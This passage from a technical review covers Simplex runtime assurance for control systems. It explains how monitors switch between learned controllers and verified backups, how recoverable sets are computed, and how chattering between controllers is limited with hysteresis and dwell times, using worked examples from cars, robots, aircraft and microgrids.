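Weak actuators can make a safe state unrecoverable. In a mathematical example from the same paper, an unstable plant at distance z from its target drifts away at speed 8z. Along one direction, the actuators can push back at a speed of 14 at most, and the safety rule permits distances up to 1.95. At 1.75 the drift equals the strongest possible push, so beyond that distance no command can bring the plant back. Designers who overlooked the actuator limit would treat every distance up to 1.95 as recoverable.

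Another cause is a backup that engineers have verified only near one operating point. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes the classical Simplex method, in which engineers approximate the plant by linear equations, design a linear backup for the approximation and use an ellipsoid as the switching boundary. The approximation gets worse away from the operating point. In a linear model of a rod balanced on a cart, a push on the cart turns the rod equally strongly at every angle, but at 60 degrees from upright a real push turns it only half as strongly as when it is upright. An ellipsoid that extends this far may contain states from which the backup cannot keep the real rod from falling.

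Other vehicles can block the backup's maneuver. A backup that steers onto the shoulder and stops needs the shoulder to be empty, so a recoverable region computed for an empty road is too large in traffic. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* lists dense traffic among the conditions that shrink this region.

Finally, the backup may start with outdated memory. An integral controller, for example, adds up past errors and bases part of its command on the total. While idle, it may keep adding errors that it cannot correct, and its first commands after the handover then respond to a situation that no longer exists. If the car's backup took 0.3 seconds to clear this total before braking, the car would travel another 6.5 m at 21.5 m/s and hit the obstacle at 8.8 m/s, even on a dry road.

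Control engineers use bumpless transfer to prepare the incoming controller's internal state. *A Minimum-Footprint Implementation of Discrete-Time ADRC* (2021) gives two ways to do it. The idle controller can run continuously and track the commands that the plant actually receives, or engineers can calculate the right internal state at the handover. *H∞ Loop-shaping for Power Tracking Control of Wind Turbines* (2025) chooses the internal state that best matches the turbine's recent inputs and outputs. *Data-driven stabilization of an oscillating flow with LTI controllers* (2024) adds a new controller with its internal state at zero and waits for the resulting disturbance to fade before exchanging controllers.

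These three papers study bumpless transfer outside runtime assurance. Their goal is to keep the new controller's first command close to the old one's last, which only partly suits runtime assurance because a backup often has to depart from the old command at once. To prove safety, designers can either reset the backup's memory to a known value at each handover or include the memory in the state when they compute the recoverable set.

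### A backup that never gives control back

A backup can also keep the plant safe but never bring it to a state in which the monitor may return control, so the mission stalls.

This happens in the second example from Miller and colleagues, where the monitor keeps the plant out of a state that the backup could not handle. The backup holds the plant in its starting state, and the monitor rejects the advanced controller's command in every cycle. This run gets 0 points under the scoring from their experiments. Leaving the advanced controller in charge throughout would have been just as safe and earned the maximum of 200 points.

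Jäger and colleagues' path-following robot came close to stalling in practice. Their offline analysis accepted only states from which the modeled robot would reach the central region around the path within 3.5 seconds. On the physical robot, one backup took an average of 2.0 seconds to regain the return region on a circle with a 5 m radius, but 12.7 seconds on one with a 1.1 m radius. The model was therefore too optimistic about recovery time on the smaller circle, though it was good enough for safety, since the backup broke no safety rule on either circle. In another configuration, a single intervention lasted more than a minute.

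A timer would prevent such waits. A forerunner of this design, described in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), returns control to the advanced controller after a minimum time that should allow the backup to stabilize the robot. If that time is too short, the advanced controller takes over before the robot has recovered. A monitor that checks the robot's state avoids this error but may wait indefinitely.

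The proof by Berrueta and colleagues covers a single switch to the backup but not the return from it. They tested the design on a full-size racecar in the rain, and the car made eight recoveries in 30 minutes. It must have gone back to its aggressive racing line between recoveries, without a certified condition for doing so.

### How designers compute the set

**Backward reachability** starts from the unsafe states and determines which other states lead to them. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, explain the standard version, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. It uses a function l(x) that is positive in safe states and zero or negative in unsafe ones, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The value of a state x is then

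V(x) = max over all commands of (min over time of l along the resulting run)

If V(x) is positive, some sequence of commands keeps the plant safe for the period considered. Otherwise, the plant becomes unsafe whatever the controller does.

The method is exact in principle, but a monitor that relies on it can still classify a state as safe when the installed backup cannot recover from it. V assumes the best possible commands, and the backup's commands may be much worse. If the example car could steer around the obstacle from 25 m away, V would be positive there, but a backup that only brakes would still crash. Designers can avoid this by using the optimal controller as the backup, or by computing the set for one fixed controller, as *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (2020) does.

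Like any limited lookahead, the calculation also misses violations that happen after the period it covers.

The standard way to compute V is to solve an equation on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per dimension, a plant with five state variables needs 10 billion points, and Lin and Bansal consider larger problems impractical. Their example of three cars avoiding each other has nine variables, so they use DeepReach, which trains a neural network to approximate V. Errors in the network can make unsafe states look safe.

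**Lyapunov functions** work like a measure of energy. Designers look for a function W(x) that falls steadily while the backup is in control. A plant that starts in a region of the form W(x) ≤ c then stays in that region and settles at its target. The region of attraction is the set of all states from which the plant settles at the target. The claimed set is the largest region of the form W(x) ≤ c that contains no unsafe state and in which W falls everywhere except at the target.

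The claimed recoverable set is too large if designers check W against the wrong equations. Suppose that x changes at the rate −x + x³ under the backup, and that the safety rule is |x| ≤ 2. Near zero the cubic term is negligible, and under the linear approximation −x, x returns to zero from any starting point. With W = x², the whole range up to 2 therefore appears recoverable. In the real plant, W falls only for |x| below 1, so the claimed set is twice as wide as the true one, and from x = 1.5, x grows without bound.

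**Barrier certificates** require less, only a function h(x) that is negative in every unsafe state and that the backup keeps from falling below zero. The example car's margin, h = g − v²/12, qualifies because it stays constant while the car brakes at 6 m/s². If the car brakes at only 4 m/s², h falls at rate v/3 and the certificate is invalid.

A valid barrier certificate proves that the plant stays in the set, but not that it settles, so recovery can still stall. Designers also cannot simply use the safety rule as the barrier. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* points out that satisfying a geometric constraint does not guarantee that some permitted command can prevent a later violation. With h = g, for example, no braking command can immediately stop the gap from shrinking.

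All three methods can also underestimate the recoverable set. Lyapunov functions often produce ellipsoids, which fit a curved or lopsided set badly. Berrueta and colleagues measured this shortfall on their plant with limited actuators, for which they know the exact region where some control can keep the plant safe. Their initial set covered about 40% of that region's area. Simulating a backup for 1.25 time units gave a set that covered about 63%, and a procedure that gradually bends and enlarges the set reached 82.9%. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because a backup needs more actuator strength to bring the plant back than to hold it in place.

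Designers can leave a margin for model error. Berrueta and colleagues' backup reduces the plant's distance from its target path at a rate γ, so at the edge of a set of radius r it pulls the plant inward at speed γr. Disturbances and model errors that push the plant outward more slowly than γr cannot drive it out of the set. The guarantee depends on how well the designers estimate the largest error.

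### Checking the plan instead of the backup

Hobbs and colleagues describe a school of thought in which the system calculates safe trajectories while it runs and can revert to the most recent one at any time, instead of relying on a verified backup. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) kept the verified backup but had already moved part of the analysis to runtime, which more than doubled the verifiable region for an inverted pendulum with a limited motor.

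Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, drop that requirement. In their design the backup can be a neural network or any other unverified program, because the monitor checks each plan it produces. One cycle runs as follows:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The backup extends it into a plan, a sequence of commands that begins with the proposed one.
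3. The monitor simulates the plan and accepts it only if it is permanently safe. The plant must break no rule during the plan, or afterwards if the last command repeats forever.
4. If the monitor accepts the plan, it stores it in place of the old one. If it rejects the plan or runs out of time, it keeps the old one.
5. The plant executes the next command of the stored plan.

The proof is by induction. The system starts with a permanently safe plan, and the monitor replaces it only with another permanently safe plan. After the plant executes one command from such a plan, the rest of the plan is also permanently safe. Every command the plant executes therefore comes from a safe plan, however bad the two controllers are.

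Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in two simulated case studies. In one, robots start on a circle and must reach the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 units apart. The backup steers them out of the circle, and a plan counts as permanently safe if it ends with the robots moving in straight lines that never cross. With seven robots, the backup produced a plan with crossing paths. The monitor rejected it, and the stored plan brought the robots to safety. With 12 robots, the monitor rejected ten plans, and all robots reached their targets with a minimum separation of 1.724 units.

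The other case study has groups of F-16 aircraft flying toward each other across a circle. The backup consists of neural networks that compress a collision-avoidance system for drones, which engineers had mostly analyzed for two aircraft at a time. Mehmood and colleagues compared this system on its own with Black-Box Simplex, which had to keep the aircraft 1,500 feet apart:

| Aircraft | Closest distance, networks alone | Closest distance, Black-Box Simplex |
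|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but Black-Box Simplex interfered less with the planned routes. The safety margin with 15 aircraft was half a foot in a simulation whose model was exact. The check may also be too slow in practice. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft, so one processor simulating 15 aircraft in turn could simulate only about seven seconds of flight in each two-second cycle. If the check takes too long, the monitor falls back on the stored plan, which is safe but may interrupt the mission.

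In their comparison of methods, Miller and colleagues write that Black-Box Simplex guarantees safety only if all safe states also form a recoverable set for the backup. Most plants do not meet this condition, as the car at 25 m illustrates. The safety proof by Mehmood and colleagues does not require it, because their monitor accepts only plans that are safe forever. The condition is necessary if a monitor checks a plan for a limited time and accepts any safe state at its end, since the plant may be beyond recovery by then.

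The proof therefore depends on the test for permanent safety. The test is easy for a car that ends its plan at rest and harder for an aircraft that cannot stop. It also requires a correct model. For example, a monitor that simulated braking at 6 m/s² would accept a plan that ends in a crash if the road were wet. For plants with random disturbances, *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) simulates many possible runs and accepts a state if the backup succeeds with a high enough probability.

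The proof also does not guarantee that the system makes progress. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that it would still hold if the monitor rejected every plan. Their aircraft start with a stored plan to fly in circles, and with such a monitor they would follow it forever.

### Choosing among several backups

Jäger and colleagues published a Simplex design with multiple candidate backups in October 2026. They verify each candidate in advance, and the monitor looks for a suitable one in every cycle. They analyzed 24 versions of a path-following controller for this design and selected two. One drives at 1.0 m/s and recovers from more states than the other, which drives at 1.5 m/s. The monitor can switch between them during a recovery.

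The recoverable set also depends on how sharply the path bends. Jäger and colleagues divided the possible curvatures into narrow ranges and computed a separate set for each. At runtime, the monitor estimates the curvature ahead and requires the state to lie in the sets for all ranges that apply. This permits more states than a single set covering every possible bend, but the monitor can wrongly treat a state as recoverable if it underestimates the curvature. On the physical robot, the estimate can understate a sharp bend because it averages over a long stretch of path to suppress noise.

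Jäger and colleagues ran 4,000 simulations using the same equations as the proof, reversing the advanced controller's steering for three seconds in each. The robot always stayed within the permitted 1 m of its path. With both backups available, the monitor let it stray 0.44 m on average before switching, a modest gain over the 0.41 and 0.39 m for the single backups.

The physical robot did much worse when the monitor predicted only one control step of 0.05 seconds, as in those simulations. The table adds up the results for three curvatures, with each backup alone and with both together:

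| Prediction | Interventions | Safety violations | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.50 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

All three violations at 0.50 seconds happened with both backups available, and Jäger and colleagues trace them to switching to the faster backup during a recovery. Neither backup had any violations at that setting when used alone, so adding a second one introduced a new type of failure.

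In a final test, a neural network drove the robot along an urban route with a prediction horizon of 0.60 seconds. It needed three brief interventions in three runs and never strayed more than 0.41 m from the route. Computing time was not a problem. In the circular tests, the slowest of 81,749 decisions left more than 45 milliseconds of the 50-millisecond cycle unused.

The longer prediction makes up for wheel slip, actuator delay and limits on acceleration, which the offline analysis leaves out. Jäger and colleagues chose its length by experiment, so the proof does not cover it. Another surface or payload might require a different length. They propose adding the missing effects to the analysis. The return rule includes hysteresis, which had no systematic effect on their results.

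### Testing the backup alone

Testers can check a claimed set by running the backup without the advanced controller or the monitor. They put the plant in a state on the edge of the set, start the backup and record whether the plant breaks a safety rule. They should also record whether it reaches the region where control may return, since a run that stays safe but never reaches that region is a stall. The backup should start with the memory it would have in a real handover.

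Lin and Bansal use a statistical version of this test for sets that a neural network has learned. They draw N random states from the claimed set, run the learned safety controller from each and count the failures k. If

Σ (from i = 0 to k) of C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

then, with confidence 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of the set is unsafe. With no failures in 3,000 runs, for example, testers can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the set is unsafe. For the three cars, accepting a few failures enlarged the usable set by 45%, while the guaranteed safe share fell from 99.999% to 99.974%.

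This fraction refers to states drawn at random from the whole set, but a monitor usually hands over near the edge, where errors do the most harm. Suppose testers check the car on the wet road at 20 m/s, with immediate braking and gaps drawn evenly from the claimed minimum of 33.3 m up to 200 m. The car actually needs 50 m to stop, so only 10% of the runs fail. If they start every run at the edge, with a gap of 33.3 m, all of them fail. Testers can also measure how much too large the set is by moving the starting states inward until the failures stop.

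Successful recoveries in normal operation are a weaker test because they may start well inside the claimed set. In the racecar recovery that Berrueta and colleagues describe in detail, the error measure that defines that set stayed below half its limit.

A bad backup can make matters worse, so it is also worth repeating the runs with the advanced controller left in charge. For the weakened robot model of Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, for example, the scripted recovery movement reduced the number of failed runs with a recoverable state from 50 to 43 out of 51 under moderate disturbances.

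The test has to use the real plant or a simulator that includes effects missing from the proof. A simulator built on the proof's own equations can reveal mistakes in the calculation, but it can't reveal errors in the model because it contains the same errors.

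## Chattering between the two controllers

A monitor that gives control back to the advanced controller too readily can harm the system, even if it switched to a working backup in time. The advanced controller then drives the plant back to the boundary, and the monitor has to intervene again. The system chatters when this cycle repeats rapidly. Testers can measure chattering as the number of switches per second, counting switches in both directions.

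Repeated interventions are not chattering if each one responds to a new danger. The racecar used by Berrueta and colleagues made eight recoveries in 30 minutes. That amounts to 16 switches, or about one every two minutes, which is reasonable for a car that keeps approaching the limit of its grip.

### One threshold for both directions

Suppose the example car follows another car that travels at a constant 20 m/s. The monitor requires a gap of at least 2v, the distance the car covers in two seconds at its speed v. The advanced controller always accelerates at 3 m/s² to close the gap, and the backup brakes at 3 m/s², more gently than before. A state with a gap of at least 2v is recoverable if the car is less than 6 m/s faster than the one ahead, because braking then reduces the required gap faster than the actual gap shrinks.

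Every 0.1 seconds, the monitor predicts the gap after one more cycle of acceleration and permits the command if that gap would be large enough. It uses the same test to take control away and to give it back.

| Time | Speed | Gap | Predicted gap | Required gap | In charge next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 20.0 m/s | 40.20 m | 40.19 m | 40.6 m | Backup |
| 0.1 s | 19.7 m/s | 40.22 m | 40.23 m | 40.0 m | Advanced |
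| 0.2 s | 20.0 m/s | 40.23 m | 40.22 m | 40.6 m | Backup |
| 0.3 s | 19.7 m/s | 40.25 m | 40.26 m | 40.0 m | Advanced |
| 0.4 s | 20.0 m/s | 40.26 m | 40.25 m | 40.6 m | Backup |

One cycle of braking lowers the required gap by 0.6 m, which is enough for the test to pass, and one cycle of acceleration undoes this. The car switches ten times a second for almost three seconds. By then the gap has grown enough to allow two cycles of acceleration in a row, and from then on the car switches every 0.2 seconds indefinitely. Every decision is correct and the car never comes too close, but it keeps jerking between acceleration and braking when holding 20 m/s would have kept it at the same distance.

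The control period limits the rate to one switch per cycle. With a period of one millisecond, the same rule could switch 1,000 times a second, and in a model where the monitor decides continuously, there is no limit. Infinitely many switches in a finite time are called Zeno behaviour. It exists only in idealized continuous models, because a digital monitor makes a finite number of decisions per second. Stability proofs often assume that it does not occur. Branicky (1993) makes this assumption in *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems*, as does *Linear Programming based Lower Bounds on Average Dwell-Time via Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2023). The assumption does not exclude chattering at a finite rate, such as ten switches a second.

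### What chattering does to the plant

Chattering wastes the advanced controller's performance. In the table above, the advanced controller is in charge half the time, but the backup cancels everything it does. Chattering also wears out actuators, as Jäger and colleagues point out for safety filters, and a monitor that applies the brakes five times a second wears them out too. Each handover can also disturb the plant, because a backup that starts with outdated memory gives a poor first command, and a chattering monitor restarts the backup repeatedly.

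Switching can even make a plant unstable when both controllers are stable on their own. *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2026) gives a pair of linear systems that shows this. The state has two components, x₁ and x₂, and the target is zero for both. Their rates of change are

- under controller A: x₁′ = −0.2x₁ − 2x₂ and x₂′ = x₁ − 0.2x₂
- under controller B: x₁′ = −0.2x₁ − x₂ and x₂′ = 2x₁ − 0.2x₂

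Under either controller alone, the state spirals into the target, taking 1.11 seconds for each quarter turn. The spiral is stretched horizontally under A and vertically under B. If the state starts on the vertical axis at distance 1 from the target with A in charge, the stretched shape multiplies the distance by √2 over the next quarter turn and the damping multiplies it by 0.80, so the state reaches the horizontal axis at distance 1.13. If B then takes over, the distance grows by the same factor and is 1.28 when the state returns to the vertical axis. A monitor that switches at every axis therefore increases the distance by 13% each time, and after ten switches it is 3.5 times what it was.

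If B instead takes over at the vertical axis and A at the horizontal, each quarter turn shrinks the distance to 57% of its previous value. *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* finds the pair stable if switches are restricted to two small regions that enforce this order. Stability therefore depends on where switches happen as well as how often.

Examples of two stable controllers forming an unstable system have been standard since Branicky published one in 1998. *Instability in the Simplest Class of Continuous Switched Linear Systems* takes Branicky's example as its model, and also describes a case in which the combined system is always stable. This holds when both controllers are stable, the state has two components, a single line through the target separates the controllers' regions, and both controllers move the plant identically on that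 line.

Testers cannot rule out instability by trying only periodic switching patterns. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) constructs a system that is stable under every periodic pattern but not under arbitrary switching.

When a Simplex monitor keeps the plant within a recoverable set, its safety proof holds for any sequence of switches. Growing oscillations from instability would therefore bring the plant to the edge of the set and trigger more interventions, but would not take it outside. However, the proof assumes that handovers are instantaneous and harmless, and chattering makes that assumption less likely to hold.

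### Hysteresis and dwell time

Hysteresis sets a stricter threshold for the return switch than for the forward switch. Suppose the monitor of the following car still takes control from the advanced controller when the gap would fall below 2v, but returns it only once the gap is at least 2.5v. Starting from the first row of the table, the backup now brakes for 1.1 seconds and the advanced controller then accelerates for 1.6 seconds. Later switches are also more than a second apart. The car no longer jerks, but its speed swings between about 17 and 22 m/s because hysteresis does not stop the advanced controller from driving too close.

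A dwell time is a minimum time that a controller must stay in charge. *Stabilizing switching signals for* (2013) explains the idea in terms of energy: each switch may add some, and slow switching gives the stable controllers time to dissipate it. For the pair above, one can calculate how much time is enough. Let

V_A = x₁² + 2x₂² and V_B = 2x₁² + x₂²

be the energies that belong to the two controllers. Each falls at a rate of 0.4 per second while its own controller is in charge, and neither is ever more than twice the other. A switch therefore at most doubles the relevant energy, and τ seconds later it is at most 2·exp(−0.4τ) times what it was before the switch. This factor is below 1 if τ is greater than ln 2/0.4, or 1.73 seconds. If each controller always stays in charge for longer than that, the state converges to the target.

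Branicky proves a stability condition that doesn't require a minimum time between switches. Whenever a controller takes over, its energy must be lower than when it last gave up control. The unstable run violates this condition because A's energy is 1.28 when it hands over to B and 3.29 when it takes over again.

A fixed dwell time forbids even two quick switches in a row, however quiet the system is otherwise. In 1999, Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, relaxed this by limiting only the number of switches N in any interval of t seconds:

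N ≤ N₀ + t/τ

Here τ is the average dwell time, and N₀, the chatter bound, allows short bursts of switching. With τ = 2 seconds and N₀ = 3, the system may switch up to three times within one second but only eight times within ten. Hespanha and Morse prove that switching among stable linear systems preserves stability if the average dwell time is long enough, whatever the chatter bound. They also show that hysteresis alone can keep average switching this slow in a scheme that chooses among controllers according to their recent prediction errors.

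For the pair above, an average dwell time of more than 1.73 seconds is enough, because N switches in t seconds multiply the energy by at most 2ᴺ·exp(−0.4t). A value that guarantees stability as a fixed dwell time does not always guarantee it as an average, as Della Rossa and Tanwani (2024) show with a counterexample in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*.

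All these theorems assume that every controller is stable on its own. The advanced controller in a Simplex system may not be, so a dwell time can limit how often the system switches but cannot by itself guarantee stability. *Adaptive Control* (2024) notes that a short dwell time leads to frequent switching and possibly instability, while a long one makes the system slow to respond.

### Why only the return may wait

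In the theorems, a dwell time applies to every switch, but in a Simplex system it must never delay the forward switch. The car in the earlier example approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s, with brakes that deliver 6 m/s² immediately, and its monitor has to switch with 34 m left. If the monitor has just returned control to the advanced controller and a dwell time forbids another switch for one second, the backup takes over with 14 m left. It needs 33.3 m to stop, so the car hits the obstacle at about 15 m/s, or 55 km/h.

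Hespanha and Morse warn that a forced dwell time can lead to finite escape in nonlinear systems, meaning that the state becomes infinite within a finite time. If x grows at the rate x², for instance, it goes from 1 to infinity in one second. *Robust output stabilization* (2009) compares dwell time with hysteresis for a supervisor that assigns each controller a range of output values. During a dwell time, the output can leave the active controller's range before any switch happens, whereas a supervisor with hysteresis can switch at once.

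Delaying only the return is enough to limit chattering, because forward and return switches alternate. If the backup always stays in control for at least T seconds, at most 2 + 2t/T switches can occur in t seconds. This corresponds to an average dwell time of T/2, so the pair above would be stable with a return delay of more than 3.47 seconds.

*An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) returns control to a data-driven controller only after the risk has been acceptable for T uninterrupted seconds. The delay depends on the plant's state, because any new risk restarts the count. The paper proves that its guarantee that the system reaches its goal still holds with this delay.

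#### What a long return delay costs

The robot controller in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* shows how designers can choose a dwell time and the drawbacks of using one. The advanced controller may act only if the state is in the claimed recoverable set and the dwell time has passed since the last forward switch. The backup can take over at any time.

To find the dwell time, the designers simulated the backup from 11,907 starting states, each on 100 random paths. They counted the robot as stabilized once it had stayed within 0.1 m of the path for at least 1.5 seconds. The longest recovery from any state in the claimed set took 12.45 seconds, and they used this as the dwell time after every intervention, however small.

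They then tested the design in simulation with a fully trained learned controller and with one whose training they had stopped early. The table gives the results for a rectangular track with sharp corners, where the robot had to stay within 1 m of the path:

| Controller | Largest deviation | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Backup alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |
| Fully trained, alone | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
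| Fully trained, with Simplex | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
| Undertrained, alone | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
| Undertrained, with Simplex | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |

Simplex kept both learned controllers within the limit, but the robot was hardly faster than with the backup alone. The 12.45-second dwell time explains much of this. At the backup's top speed of 0.5 m/s, the robot covers 6.2 m in that time, and the sides of the track are only 7.5 and 10 m long. An intervention at one corner therefore leaves the backup in control for most of the way to the next. On a smoothly curved track, the fully trained controller apparently needed no intervention and lost no speed.

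The 0.936 m deviation also exceeds 0.681 m, the maximum the designers had found for states in the claimed set. They attribute this to sharp turns that their analysis did not cover. A dwell time taken from the same simulations does not account for these turns either, and recovery on a sharp turn may take longer than 12.45 seconds.

### Return conditions that look at the state

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) derives both switching conditions from a barrier certificate h, which must not fall below zero. The paper applies the design to a microgrid, a small local power network, in which a neural network controls the voltage of a solar installation and a conventional voltage controller serves as the backup. The voltage must stay within 3% of its target.

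The monitor uses a Taylor expansion to predict h at the end of the next control period and subtracts the largest possible prediction error. It switches to the backup if the result is zero or less, or if some state variable could leave its permitted range within that period. Damare and colleagues prove that this condition catches every command that could lead to an unsafe or unrecoverable state. The condition is also not very cautious. In a test with a bad controller that raised the voltage, the monitor switched about three control periods, or 9 milliseconds, before the voltage would have left the permitted range.

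The return condition has no such proof. The monitor gives control back if

h ≥ mη|ḣ|

where η is the control period, ḣ is the rate at which h is changing, and m is a number of periods that the designers choose. A similar margin applies to the permitted range of each state variable. The idea is that if h went on changing at its present rate, it would take at least m periods to reach zero.

If m = 10, h = 0.05 and |ḣ| = 1 per second, then with the actual control period of 3.2 milliseconds the right-hand side is 10 × 0.0032 × 1 = 0.032, which is less than h, so the monitor returns control to the advanced controller. But ḣ is the rate of change under the backup controller, and h may change at a very different rate under the advanced one. If the advanced controller makes h fall at 5 per second, h reaches zero after 10 milliseconds, about three control periods instead of ten, and the monitor has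 to switch back almost immediately.

Damare and colleagues note that designers could guarantee m periods without a forward switch by using the highest rate possible anywhere in the permitted range. If that rate were 5 per second, the monitor would have to wait until h reached 0.16. The researchers decided against this because it might leave the backup in control for longer than desired.

They consider the heuristic harmless because they think the return condition does not affect safety. This is not quite true of their switching logic, which applies the forward condition only while the advanced controller is already in charge, so the first command after a return goes to the plant unchecked. In the example, that command would be dangerous only if it made h fall faster than 15.6 per second, which may be impossible in practice, but the return condition does not rule it out. Phan and colleagues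 avoid the gap by requiring the forward condition to be false in every state where the monitor returns control. Designers who use the heuristic can get the same protection by also checking the forward condition on the proposed command before each return.

#### Retraining the advanced controller before it returns

Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex Architecture uses one of two methods to decide when to return control to the advanced controller. For a simulated artificial pancreas, a device that gives insulin to people with diabetes, the monitor simulates the advanced controller for ten steps from the current state and returns control if the forward condition would not be met during that time. Unlike the barrier heuristic, this method accounts for what the advanced controller would do, but it relies on an accurate model of the plant.

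For a simulated rover that must avoid obstacles, the monitor uses a distance margin. At the top speed of 0.8 m/s, it makes the forward switch when the nearest obstacle would be less than 0.41 m away, which covers the braking distance and a safety allowance. It returns control only when that distance is at least 0.81 m. The rover takes five control steps to cover the extra 0.4 m at top speed, so no forward switch can happen in the first few steps after a return. Phan and colleagues report that the exact length of the simulation or size of the margin made little difference.

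Both rules return control to a controller that has just made a mistake and could easily repeat it. Neural Simplex therefore retrains the network while the backup controls the plant. At each step, the network proposes a command that is not sent to the plant. The system simulates the command's effect for one step and penalizes the network if the command would have triggered a forward switch.

The penalty was essential. In a separate experiment with an inverted pendulum, Phan and colleagues replaced each unrecoverable command with the backup's command and trained some networks only on the replacement. These networks proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, apparently because their training never included the consequences of such commands. Networks trained with penalties did so in none.

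The backup took over in 456 of the rover's 10,000 runs, for an average of about 16 seconds each, which gave the network roughly 71,000 retraining updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the backup in 1,000 new runs. After retraining, the number of runs that triggered the forward condition fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. The number that timed out rose from 35 to 50 before falling to 22. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so these results do not show how well retraining would work in new surroundings.

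For the artificial pancreas, Phan and colleagues deliberately started with a poorly trained network. It triggered 250 forward switches in the first 400 runs and none in the remaining 9,600. Retraining removed the cause of the repeated switching, which neither hysteresis nor a dwell time can do. Because retraining works gradually, the system still needs a return condition that prevents chattering in the meantime.

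### Whether filters avoid the problem

Hobbs and colleagues expect filters to avoid chatter, and the car-following example supports this. A filter could enforce the same two-second gap by permitting the highest acceleration that keeps the predicted gap large enough. Starting from the first row of the table, it would let the car accelerate at 0.98 m/s² for one cycle, then brake at no more than 0.05 m/s², easing off as the car settles at 20 m/s. The switch would instead alternate between 3 m/s² of acceleration and 3 m/s² of braking.

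But this filter receives the exact gap. If its sensor alternately overstated and understated the gap by 10 cm, the filter would go back and forth between accelerating and braking at about 1 m/s² every cycle. It would chatter as fast as the switch, with acceleration and braking a third as strong.

Safety filters also chatter in practice. In *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023) studied filters that predict the plant's future to keep it safe but try to minimize only the change to the next command. They attribute jerky motion and oscillations near the boundary to ignoring later corrections. Their own filter also takes those corrections into account. In experiments with a small quadrotor, it reduced chattering by more than a factor of four compared with earlier versions and kept the safety guarantees.

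A filter intervenes more gently than a switch, but not necessarily less often. Testers comparing the two should record how much the commands change from one cycle to the next, because a filter can chatter without handing over control.

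## What a proof of the switching logic covers and what it leaves to test

The monitor and the backup are small programs, so engineers can verify them completely. The resulting proof holds whatever the advanced controller does, so even a very bad neural network cannot make the system unsafe, and stress-testing the switch may seem redundant. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, points out that assuring a safety-critical system means showing that there are no surprises, not just that things work; tests alone cannot show the absence of surprises.

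Recent work supports much of this argument. Engineers can prove simple monitors and backups correct, and these proofs cover almost anything the advanced controller might command. But the proofs cannot show that the real machine behaves as they assume, and they cover only the requirements the designers wrote down.

### NASA's machine-checked framework

In 2024, Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, proved a general safety rule for Simplex in PVS, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The induction proof for recoverable sets moves from one control cycle to the next. The NASA rule instead lets the plant move continuously and the monitor check it only from time to time. Its user has to supply equations of motion for the plant under each controller, and four further items:

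- the safety property S, which must always be true
- the switch condition M, which must be true for the advanced controller to stay in charge
- the handover property G, which must be true when the backup takes over
- the sampling interval τ, the longest time between two checks of M

The system is safe if the user can prove three statements:

1. At the start, S is true, and so is M or G.
2. If the advanced controller runs from a safe state while the monitor checks M at least every τ seconds, S stays true. If M is false at the end of the run, G is true.
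3. If the backup starts in a state where G is true, S stays true for as long as the backup runs.

G describes a set of states from which the plant is claimed to be recoverable. The monitored condition M must be strict enough that the plant is still in that set when the monitor detects that M no longer holds. PVS checks the reasoning but not the choice of the safety requirement S. If the designers leave a hazard out of S, the proof can still be valid, but it won't cover that hazard.

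Slagel and colleagues apply the rule to a vehicle that starts from rest and must stop before a line in front of a wall. The advanced controller may choose any acceleration up to a limit A, and the backup brakes at A. Suppose the line is 100 m away and A is 4 m/s². G then requires the vehicle to have covered at most 50 m and to be traveling at no more than 20 m/s. At both limits, the vehicle needs another 50 m to stop, so it just reaches the line.

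M has to be stricter because the vehicle keeps moving between checks. If the monitor checks every second, it has to switch to the backup once the vehicle has passed 32 m, which it reaches at 16 m/s under full acceleration. If a check comes just before that point, the vehicle will be at the edge of G by the next check, at 50 m and 20 m/s. Slagel and colleagues report discovering the limit on the sampling interval while working on the proof. Here the limit is 5 seconds, the time the vehicle needs to reach the edge of G from rest.

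The proof treats the advanced controller as a black box, but the limit A still applies to the vehicle's actual acceleration, not the acceleration the controller commands. On a 5% downhill slope, gravity adds about 0.5 m/s² to the vehicle's acceleration and reduces its braking deceleration by the same amount. The same monitor would then let the vehicle run about 17 m past the line, even if the advanced controller never commanded more than 4 m/s².

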